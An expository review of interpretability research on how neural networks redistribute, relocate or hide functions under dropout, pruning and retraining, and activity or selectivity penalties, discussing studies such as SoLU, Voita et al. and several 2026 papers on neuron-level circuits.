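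Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, repeated the comparison in much larger models. In their 3.9-billion-parameter model, the dropout rate rose from zero at the first layer to 80 per cent at the last, and all the rates declined to zero over the course of training. They compared it with a model of the same size trained without dropout:

| Layers used after training | Loss without dropout | Loss with dropout |
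|---|---|---|
| All | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Every other layer skipped | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| Last quarter removed | 3.834 | 2.143 |

Skipping every other layer raised the ordinary model's perplexity from about 6 to about 630, but the dropout model's only rose to about 8. The dropout model stayed robust even though dropout had been phased out by the end of training, which is another case of a temporary constraint having lasting effects.

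Spare copies are only one possible explanation. Dropping a whole layer removes everything in it at once, so the penalty depends on the layer's total contribution. A second copy of a function therefore gives protection only if it is in a different layer. The penalty on each layer is weighted by p/(1−p), where p is the layer's dropout rate. This weight is 4 for a rate of 80 per cent and 0.67 for 40 per cent, so by the rule from the two-path example, the layer with the lower rate should carry six times as much of a shared function. In this case the first layer is never dropped, so training may move work towards it instead of duplicating that work.

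Such a move would help explain why removing the last quarter did so little damage. It can't explain all of it, because skipping every other layer also removes half of the early layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues applied dropout only to alternate layers, their models performed better with layers skipped, but no better with the final layers removed. Robustness therefore depended on which layers dropout had removed in training. The researchers did not trace individual functions, so their results can't show whether functions were copied or moved.

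There is less evidence about dropping attention heads, the components that act as backups in GPT-2. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) proposed dropping entire heads to keep a few from dominating a layer. Fan and colleagues also tried dropping heads and found it less effective than dropping layers. Elhoushi and colleagues say it is an open question whether dropping heads or neurons would make a model as robust as dropping layers does.

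### Facts that resist editing

Liu and colleagues looked for signs that language models store spare copies of facts. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, each with and without ordinary dropout. The models without dropout did better on every measure of ability.

The researchers then tried to change facts in the BERT models, such as which object went with a given subject. The editing method MEND, which alters weights, succeeded slightly more often on the model without dropout. Another method, ReFT, which alters internal activations, worked equally well on both models. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to edit. They did not look for the copies, and the dropout model's lower general ability could also have affected the edits.

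### Compensation without dropout

Because the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout, McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. But OpenAI did train GPT-2 with dropout, which may still have made its backup heads stronger or more numerous.

Dropout is a more plausible cause of backup heads, which write the same answer as the heads they replace, than of repair by normalisation or erasure neurons. Neither of those repairs involves a spare copy of the missing component, so dropout is not needed to explain them.

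McGrath and colleagues conjecture that there is a "natural dropout". If ordinary training occasionally breaks a component, networks that can tolerate the loss would have an advantage even when nobody deliberately switches components off. They did not test this, and they mention superposition as another possible cause.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of compensation in the same language model trained with and without dropout, on the same data and with several seeds. The materials may already exist, since Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured repair in the Pythia family. A researcher could ablate each head in both versions and compare the head's direct and total effects. Holding the later heads at their original outputs would separate their response from that of normalisation. Because dropout also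 changes how well a model performs, the comparison should include pairs of models with equal loss as well as pairs with equal training.

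## Where do functions go when a network is pruned and retrained?

Pruning permanently removes individual weights, heads, or whole layers, whereas dropout switches a part off for one training step. Deleting individual weights removes connections but leaves every neuron and head in place. Deleting a head removes one route between token positions, although other heads in the same layer may read from the same positions. Deleting a whole layer removes all of its heads and neurons.

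Retraining a pruned network can move a function to the parts that remain. Near the end of the original training, the loss is close to a minimum, so the weights barely change. Pruning raises the loss, and retraining then adjusts the surviving weights that can lower it, like path b in the earlier two-path example. In a large network, many parts could take over the lost function. A part that already carries a related signal may need only a small change, while another would have to learn the function from scratch.

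### Attention heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned models that translate English into Russian. An encoder reads the English sentence and a decoder writes the Russian one. The encoder had six layers of eight attention heads. Starting from a trained model, they multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so they could delete the heads whose gates had closed.

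A translation model pruned to ten of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, a model with four heads lost only 0.25 points.

Voita and colleagues classified the surviving heads' functions by which words the heads attended to. A positional head attends most strongly to a neighbouring word at least 90 per cent of the time. A syntactic head links words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a guess based on word position would. With 17 heads left, the model still had heads of every type. With fewer, some positional heads also began to link grammatically related words, and the researchers wrote that functions "drift" to other heads.

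They had expected some functions to move, so they froze the decoder during this experiment to keep the functions of deleted encoder heads from migrating there. However, the encoder's MLP layers remained trainable and could have taken over some of these functions.

The drift is evidence that surviving heads began attending to the same positions as the deleted ones. It is less certain that they took over the function, because an attention pattern doesn't show what a head outputs or whether the translation depends on that output. Several heads followed the same relation even in the full model, so a head just below the threshold could have crossed it after a small change.

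A pruned network can also keep much of its performance without the remaining parts taking over the work of the removed ones. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) deleted a large share of heads from trained models without retraining and saw little loss in performance, and some layers worked with a single head.

Voita and colleagues also pruned heads throughout the model, then trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer. The smallest pruned model scored 28.90 on the standard WMT data, and its newly trained counterpart scored 28.41. The researchers suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them. If so, the pruned models did better partly because their heads were first trained in a larger model, although they may also have benefited from extra training.

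### Relearning a concept after its neurons are gone

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to follow one concept to its new location. They used DistilBERT and DistilGPT2, which are smaller versions of BERT and GPT-2, and a 12-layer GPT-2. The task was named entity recognition, in which a model marks words that name a person, a place, an organisation or something else. The main experiment went as follows:

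1. Train each model on the task for three epochs.
2. For every neuron, calculate the average activation on location names and on other words. Rank the neurons by the difference between the two averages.
3. Set the weights of the top half of all neurons to zero.
4. Retrain on the same task for up to eight epochs, then rank the neurons again.

The numbering of the neurons implies that they are the 768 entries of each layer's output vector, not the MLP neurons described earlier. A location signal found in that vector could come from that layer or any earlier one.

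The table gives F1, an accuracy score that penalises both missed names and false alarms, with 1 as the best possible value.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

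DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to recognize location names when half the neurons were pruned, and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. The recovered ability had to depend on the remaining neurons, so it relocated in a broad sense. But the damage wasn't specific to locations. In one run, F1 fell to 0.049 on location names and to 0.028 on all types of name together.

In the random-pruning control, deleting random neurons from DistilGPT2 did much more harm than deleting the location neurons, which casts doubt on the claim that Lo and colleagues had removed the neurons that mattered most. In both cases, DistilGPT2 also scored higher after retraining than before pruning, which suggests that the original three epochs had left it undertrained. Giving an unpruned copy the same extra training would have shown how much of the later gain came from recovery.

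Lo and colleagues report that the concept moved from late layers to earlier ones in both distilled models. They scored each neuron by its rank and calculated each layer's share of the high-scoring neurons. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22 to 9 per cent, while layer 4's rose from 14 to 20 per cent. Pruning the neurons for person names gave a similar result. In GPT-2, the high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly after retraining, but the largest change was in the last layer, whose share rose from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent.

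The DistilGPT2 result may be reversed. In the concept-pruning table, the last layer's share falls from 26 to 8 per cent and layer 5's rises from 15 to 21 per cent. But the random-pruning table lists the same model before pruning with 7 per cent in the last layer and 21 per cent in layer 5, and its figures for the other layers also match those labelled as coming after concept pruning. One of the two tables therefore probably has its columns swapped. The error is more likely in the concept-pruning table, because GPT-2 had almost no high-scoring neurons in its last layer before pruning.

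If so, the last layer's share in DistilGPT2 rose from 8 to 26 per cent after concept pruning and from 7 to 28 per cent after random pruning. The concept would have moved to later layers, not earlier ones, and random pruning would have had nearly the same effect on the last layer. In that case, only DistilBERT would support the main result.

The score is also a weak measure of movement because it is a neuron's rank within one model. Some neurons always score near the top, however weakly the model represents locations. Removing the top half raises the ranks of the remaining neurons even before retraining, so the before-and-after shares combine this change in rank with whatever the model learned during retraining.

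#### Did the new neurons keep their old concepts?

Lo and colleagues estimated what each neuron represented before pruning and after retraining from the five words that activated it most strongly at each stage. They compared the average meanings of the two sets of words using word vectors from another model. In DistilBERT, neurons that scored highly for the pruned concept after retraining tended to have responded to similar words before pruning. The researchers suggest that these neurons were "primed" to relearn the concept, but caution that the relationship is unclear.

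The figures for person names give more reason for caution. After retraining, the last two layers had the highest average scores for person names, 0.80 and 0.87, but their average similarity to what they had represented before was 0.11 and 0.04. Most neurons there had changed what they responded to.

A relearned concept can share a neuron with an older one. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, it responded most strongly to "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Another neuron kept responding to "exist" and began responding to the names "Hoover" and "Spencer". These examples don't establish that retraining made neurons mix concepts more overall, since many may have mixed them just as much before.

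### Weights in a vision model

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compares whole circuits, rather than the single components that location scores and attention patterns describe. It studies DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned the model with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products. Zhang then retrained the model for two epochs with the deleted weights held at zero, and searched for a small circuit behind each of 100 classes.

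The first version of the study, from March 2026, gave these averages:

| Weights removed | Circuit's share of original connections | Circuit's share of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 29.0% |
| 10% | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| 30% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 19.9% | 37.8% |
| 70% | 12.9% | 41.6% |

At 70 per cent pruning, the circuits had 2.5 times fewer connections than in the unpruned model. Most of that reduction came from the pruning itself, which left only 30 per cent of the original connections. A circuit with 12.9 per cent of the original connections uses 43 per cent of those that remain, a larger share than before pruning. Zhang concluded that pruning had caused the model to distribute its computation over more components and called this "representation spreading".

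The table is poor evidence for that conclusion. More than half of the rise in nodes appears when only a tenth of the weights are gone, and the unpruned model was not retrained for two epochs as the pruned models were. In another measurement, retraining explains nearly all of the drop seen after 10 per cent pruning. A sparse autoencoder captured 99.3 per cent of the variation in the last layer of the original model, 96.0 per cent after pruning and retraining, and 96.1 per cent in an unpruned model with the same retraining.

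Zhang revised the study in November 2026 and dropped the claim of redistribution from the abstract and conclusion. The revision adds the retrained, unpruned twin and compares circuits that reproduce their model's decisions equally well. These circuits contain about 15 per cent of the nodes in an unpruned model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the models pruned by 70 per cent. The increase over the retrained twin is 0.58 points (uncertainty range 0.28 to 0.89). The extra nodes are mostly MLP neurons, attention outputs and normalised vectors.

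Even this small increase depends on how normalisation is handled. LayerNorm can amplify the few nodes that remain when others are silenced, so Zhang prevented this. Without that restriction, the difference between circuits in the unpruned and 70 per cent pruned models was not distinguishable from zero. The order of the images used in the search also mattered. Circuits in a 90 per cent pruned model were 6.1 points larger than in the unpruned one when all images of one class were shown first, compared with 1.5 points when the images were shuffled.

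Probes tested spreading more directly, because a probe would need more neurons to recognise a class that was spread over more of them. In the early layers, the best eight neurons identified a class with a score of 0.880 (chance is 0.5) after 70 per cent pruning, compared with 0.884 in the retrained twin. Later layers showed no change. The early layers lost noticeable class information only at 90 per cent pruning.

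Circuit size doesn't show where a function went, because a circuit could move to entirely different nodes and stay the same size. Comparing the nodes themselves is difficult because two searches of the same model, with the images in the same order, agreed on only 65 per cent of the nodes that either search selected.

There is better evidence that surviving weights compensate for deleted ones. Zhang pruned 70 per cent of the weights without retraining, then restored those belonging to one class's original circuit. This undid 94 per cent of the damage to the classes tested, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid 8 per cent. The deleted circuit weights had clearly mattered, yet retraining with the pruned weights still missing brought accuracy over all 1,000 classes to 80.4 per cent, close to the retrained twin's 81.6 per cent. The remaining weights must have changed to compensate,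 but the experiments don't show which ones did so for a given class.

Pruning didn't make the model systematically easier to interpret. The average score for how well an important neuron distinguished its class fell from 0.853 to 0.773 with retraining alone, and was 0.791 in the pruned model. The weights divided more cleanly into modules, but class circuits shared as many nodes as before. Zhang contrasts this with language models trained with sparse weights, which have much smaller circuits than dense models.

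### Whole layers in language models

Deleting layers does more visible damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two to seven layers from each of four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers that changed the residual stream least, then tested six abilities. The table shows the share of the original score that remained before retraining. For safety and knowledge, this share is calculated after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

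| Ability | Share remaining across the four models |
|---|---|
| Calling a software function correctly | 0–5% |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 0–7% |
| Producing data in a required format | 4–49% |
| Following instructions | 20–66% |
| Refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones | 29–64% |
| General knowledge | At chance to 68% |

The researchers then retrained on about a million tokens of examples answered by the original model. In the Llama model, the average share of the original scores, with each ability capped at 100 per cent, rose from 35 per cent after pruning to 83 per cent. Mathematics remained the weakest ability. The average implies that function calling, which had fallen to zero, recovered to at least about half of its original score.

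Mathematical ability recovered slowly during retraining. When Dhoka and colleagues extended training on an even mixture of data to 4.48 million tokens, three of the four models retained significantly more mathematical ability than models trained on a specially planned mixture with a shorter final run. The advantage remained significant in only one model when the test also accounted for differences between random seeds.

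After pruning, the Llama model produced readable function calls for only 6 per cent of prompts. A model that can't write the required format scores zero even if it could still choose the right function, so a drop to zero doesn't mean that the deleted layers contained the whole ability. Retraining may have restored the model's ability to format the call while most of the process before that step was still intact.

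In the Llama model, fully retraining only the last three surviving layers worked almost as well as training small added matrices in every layer. In the other three models, it recovered 5 to 18 points less than the matrices did. Llama's deleted layers had all been next to those final three, while each of the other models had lost at least one layer further back. This would make sense if retraining works best near the deleted layers, but the experiment covered only four models, and the two forms of retraining also used different learning rates and numbers of trainable weights.

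### Relearned or revived?

If a pruned network's score recovers after retraining, the network may have rebuilt the function in a new place or reconnected an existing copy to the output. The simplest check is to measure the score before retraining, when a backup like the heads studied by Gong and colleagues would already be contributing. DistilGPT2 kept 89 per cent of its original F1 right after losing its location neurons, so retraining had little to restore.

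In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to perform breadth-first search, which explores a network of points level by level. They then reset one type of component to random values in every layer, retrained the whole model and timed its recovery. All versions eventually regained near-perfect accuracy. The model recovered fastest after they reset the MLP layers, more slowly after they reset attention's value and output projections, more slowly still after they reset its query and key projections, and slowest after they reset all of attention.

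When each was trained alone on a related search task, MLP layers learned it less well than attention did, so they aren't simply quicker learners. Peng and colleagues therefore infer that most of the procedure had survived in attention, and that retraining only had to restore the MLP layers' supporting role. Resetting attention destroyed more of the procedure itself.

Recovery speed means little without such a comparison. DistilBERT recovered in two epochs, but it had originally learned the task in only three. Its surviving neurons could have held a damaged copy of the ability, or the general language knowledge they retained could have made the task easy to relearn.

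Withholding information during retraining gives a stronger test. Peng and colleagues had a model memorise random token sequences, reset one type of component, and retrained the model on only 10 per cent of the sequences. Because the sequences are random, retraining on some doesn't help the model predict the others. If the model can again recall sequences from the other 90 per cent, the information must have survived in parts they hadn't reset. They conclude from these experiments that MLP layers store most of the sequences and that attention helps the model access them.

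Lo et al. and Dhoka et al. both retrained on examples of the abilities they had damaged, so their results can't distinguish new learning from revival in this way. A researcher could leave location names out of the retraining loss and test whether the model recognises them again. Mathematics is harder to test because almost any worked problem teaches something that applies to others.

None of these tests identifies the new site. Identifying it would require ablating the suspected replacement in the original network, both with the main component working and with it switched off. If neither ablation affects the function, but removing the same part after retraining destroys it, the part acquired its role during retraining. Voita and colleagues did not run this test on the heads that began to follow grammar, nor did Lo and colleagues on the neurons that began to respond to place names.

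## Does a penalty on neuron activity remove features or hide them?

A penalty on neuron activity trains the network to use fewer neurons at a time but, unlike pruning, deletes nothing. Interpretability researchers hope that each active neuron will then represent one recognisable feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in German". A person could then tell what the network represents by looking at the few active neurons.

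A lower penalty doesn't prove that the network has lost any features. The network may have made their signals too weak to add much to the penalty, or spread them across neurons in a pattern that nobody looks for.

### Smaller activations, same output

The most common activity penalty, L1, is λ Σ|vᵢ|, the sum of the sizes of the activations multiplied by a strength λ. Suppose a layer's neurons use ReLU, and a weight matrix W turns their activations v into the layer's output, Wv. Training can multiply every weight and bias leading into the neurons by some number α between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are, so the activations shrink to αv. If training also divides the next weights by α, the output is

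(W/α)(αv) = Wv.

When α = 0.1, the penalty falls by 90 per cent, but the same neurons respond to the same inputs and the network computes the same function. The penalty itself does not stop α from shrinking further.

Weight decay limits this escape, because the next weights have to grow as the activations shrink. Take one neuron with average activation a and a single outgoing weight w, and let μ be the strength of the weight decay. Ignoring the incoming weights, the neuron's cost after rescaling is

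λαa + μw²/α²,

which is lowest when α³ = 2μw²/(λa). If a and w both equal 1, the activation shrinks by half when λ is 16 times μ, but λ has to be 2,000 times μ before it shrinks by nine tenths.

With weight decay, the L1 penalty also affects how the network arranges its functions. At the best α, a neuron's penalty is proportional to (a|w|)^(2/3), where a|w| is the size of its contribution to the output. If a neuron contributing 1 has a penalty of 1, two neurons contributing ½ each have a total penalty of 2 × (½)^(2/3) ≈ 1.26. Training therefore lowers the loss by concentrating a function in one neuron. Dropout has the opposite effect because its penalty is smallest when the contribution is spread across many inputs.

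The activation function can also prevent a network from evading the penalty by rescaling its weights. A sigmoid neuron's output stays between 0 and 1, and halving its input doesn't halve its output. For example, an input of 2 gives 0.88, and an input of 1 gives 0.73. Larger outgoing weights therefore can't fully compensate for smaller incoming ones. A ReLU neuron with an upper limit on its output can still shrink freely if it never reaches that limit. Capping the number of active neurons or nonzero weights avoids the problem because rescaling doesn't change which numbers are zero.

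If LayerNorm directly follows the penalised activations, the network can still lower the penalty by shrinking them. LayerNorm restores their size before the next weights are applied, so those weights don't have to grow to compensate, and weight decay on them doesn't prevent the shrinking.

### Superposition and the SoLU experiment

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), when they tried to make a language model's neurons easier to interpret. They wanted fewer polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. One well-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

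They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, projecting the neurons' activity onto its direction gives 1. Projecting onto either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two features are active together at strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active at the same time, and networks with many neurons have room for far more directions that barely interfere. Each neuron then helps represent several features, so someone examining one neuron at a time sees a mixture of them.

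Elhage and colleagues did not add a penalty to the loss. They replaced the MLP layers' usual activation function with one that suppresses spread-out activity directly:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The fraction is a softmax, so the neurons' shares add up to 1. A neuron with a much larger input than the others gets a share close to 1, so its value barely changes. When several neurons have similar inputs, they split the total and their values all shrink.

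Models with this change performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more. With an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU, models at every size from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models within 5 per cent of their own size.

This four-neuron example illustrates what LayerNorm can restore. The first row has a feature on a single neuron, the second has a feature spread over all four, and the third is the sum of the first two inputs.

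| Input to the neurons | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, −0.00, 0.02, −0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to less than a third of its length, and LayerNorm restores it exactly. After SoLU, the spread-out feature's largest value is 0.44, compared with 3.79 for the single-neuron feature, so a person inspecting the activations at that point could easily dismiss it as noise. After LayerNorm, the two vectors have the same length, and the next weights can use both equally well.

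In the third row, the spread-out pattern almost disappears. The last three values differ by about 0.01, compared with 2 in the second row. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models similarly have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are active, and spread-out features have a large effect only when no single-neuron features are active.

They also point out that LayerNorm cancels the softmax's denominator, because the denominator only rescales the whole vector. A model that multiplied each input by exp(xᵢ) alone would therefore behave identically, although its activations before LayerNorm would differ greatly. The numerator still matters because it favours large inputs over small ones.

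### Were the neurons easier to read?

To measure readability, some of the researchers rated neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading roughly 20 passages in which it responded strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one.

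In models with one to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. In the 50-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. Only 60 neurons were examined per model, so this is a difference of about five neurons and could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so part of the gain may come from the LayerNorm rather than SoLU.

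SoLU also helped the researchers explain neurons in early MLP layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found separate neurons there for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

But the ratings covered only strong responses, measured before LayerNorm, so a feature hidden in weak activations could not have lowered the score. Elhage and colleagues therefore also looked at passages that activated a neuron at various strengths, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more passages didn't fit the apparent feature when activations were measured after LayerNorm, especially among the weak activations.

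One of the researchers then sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when the words describe parts of the body. Weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. Hidden features would produce this pattern, but the check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the person sorting the passages knew which side of LayerNorm each came from.

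The recovery in performance is also indirect evidence. The researchers added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may explain some of the recovery. They later concluded that at least part of it came from features passing through in small activations, and warned that looking only at SoLU's output could "create a false sense that one understands all the features".

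In a note added after publication, they were more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments weakened that hope, at least for models designed to give strong activations a single meaning, and they no longer consider the measure a good guide for choosing between designs. The ratings therefore support only the narrower claim that SoLU made the strong responses of many neurons easier to explain.

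### A penalty that did remove something

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, found a different result in image classifiers. They penalised class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond to one class of image more than to the others. (A unit here is one feature map, a filter's responses across the whole image.) Their selectivity index for a unit is

SI = (m − r) / (m + r + ε),

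where m is the unit's average activation for its favourite class, r is its average over all other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

The penalty was the average index multiplied by a strength. It applied to every layer except the last, which has to separate the classes, and 20 networks with different seeds were trained at each strength. Because the index is a ratio, multiplying all of a unit's activations by α leaves it essentially unchanged, so rescaling doesn't reduce this penalty as it does an L1 penalty.

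| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet, no penalty | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| The same, moderate penalty | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| The same, stronger penalty | 0.12 | About the same as with no penalty |

In ResNet20, a smaller network trained on a ten-class image dataset, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

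These networks had another way to keep their selectivity. Suppose unit 1 averages 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and unit 2 averages 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. Each unit has an index of only ⅓. But subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and adding 1 to both results gives 2 and 0, an index of 1. The next layer can calculate this difference with its ordinary weights, so a network could satisfy the penalty by mixing its units without losing the distinction between classes.

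#### Two checks for hidden selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which takes two networks' activations on the same images and finds the weighted combinations of units in each that correlate most strongly with each other. They converted those correlations into a distance, which is zero if one layer is a linear remix of the other. Networks with different seeds always differ somewhat, so for each penalty strength they measured the distances between all 190 pairs of penalised networks as a baseline, then the distances between each penalised network and each unpenalised one.

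If the penalty had only remixed the units, penalised networks should have been about as far from unpenalised networks as from each other. They were significantly farther from unpenalised networks, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18, and the gap widened as the penalty grew. The penalty had therefore changed more than the arrangement of the units. However, the baseline covered variation among penalised networks only, so some of the gap could be due to seed-to-seed variation if unpenalised networks vary more. CCA also compares whole layers, so a larger distance doesn't show that selectivity in particular was lost.

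The other check searched for selectivity directly. For each layer, an optimiser found the rotation of the units' activations that gave the highest selectivity index. The researchers then applied that rotation to new images and measured the index again. With the cat and dog units, this search would find the difference between the two units' activations, which has an index of 1.

As the penalty grew, the best rotation recovered less selectivity on average across the network. Selectivity had therefore fallen in combinations of units as well as in single units, which is good evidence that the penalty removed most of it. The best rotation always recovered more selectivity than the individual units had, but an optimiser that searches for the highest value will find more even when none is hidden.

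In the last two convolutional layers, the best rotation recovered about the same amount of selectivity at every penalty strength. The final layer assigns classes by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so an accurate network must keep the classes easy to separate in those activations. If the penalty made individual units in those convolutional layers less selective, it hid their selectivity instead of removing it.

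### Why the two results differ

The image networks could have preserved their selectivity by remixing their units, but the evidence suggests that in most layers they didn't. A network evidently needs some benefit from hiding features, as well as a way to hide them.

In SoLU models without the extra LayerNorm, suppressing spread-out activity reduced performance as much as removing 30 to 50 per cent of the parameters, so any path that let spread-out features through would lower the loss. ResNet20 lost 60 per cent of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, so a hidden copy of that selectivity would not have lowered the loss, and training would not have favoured building one. The exception near the output fits this explanation, because those layers do need to separate the classes.

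The direction of the constraint matters too. SoLU pushes features onto single neurons, while the selectivity penalty pushes class information off them. When Leavitt and Morcos reversed their penalty to reward selectivity, accuracy fell even at the lowest strength they tried, and to about 25 per cent in ResNet18 at a high strength. Rewarding selectivity is closer to what interpretability researchers want, but it lowers performance, as SoLU did without LayerNorm.

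The experiments also differ in thoroughness. The rotation search covered every linear combination of units in a layer and used 20 seeds, but it would miss selectivity that only a nonlinear calculation could recover. There were stronger reasons to expect hidden features in the SoLU models, yet the only direct search for them was the informal check of weak activations. A more powerful test would set those activations to zero before LayerNorm and measure how much the model's predictions worsened.

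### How much is there to hide?

If ordinary networks store few features in superposition, there is less for a penalty on neuron activity to hide. The usual evidence for superposition was that many neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 argue that researchers misread those neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.

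In the essay, Cammarata also blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron for cats and cars, on flaws in its design and weak tools for studying it. With later design improvements and no change in size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the model, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. If that is generally true, a penalty that leaves a network short of neurons should make it lose detail rather than hide features in mixtures.

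According to a report in MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape common to both. The same report quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

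Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Earlier comparisons examined an MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. They examined the neurons before that mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough.

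Setting all the MLP neurons outside the circuit to their average values left the model's preference for the correct verb almost intact, while setting the 200 circuit neurons to their averages almost eliminated it. The second test is more relevant to hidden features, because if a spare copy of the function had been active in other neurons, the preference should have partly survived.

The researchers also studied a harder task than subject-verb agreement, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The groups clearly do something close to what their labels suggest, but the researchers chose these neurons because they were readable,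 and they say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron adds the same vector each time, scaled by its activation. If it served two unrelated features, that vector should tend to contain both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

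One neuron in the study responds both to a password-cracking tool and to the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron's inputs alone look like an arbitrary mixture, so some apparent superposition may come from studying a neuron's inputs without its output. Facts in these models were still spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

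#### The weak activations again

Most of this evidence is about strong activations, but SoLU's hidden features were in weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with a single function depends heavily on how many weak activations one counts, but says these mostly come from related material. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. SoLU's "left" and "right" neuron, by contrast, responded weakly to unrelated text after LayerNorm, though that model's design favoured hiding features.

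In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and only a few run for any given token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Their descriptions of neurons were most precise for the strongest activations, which the model depended on most. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

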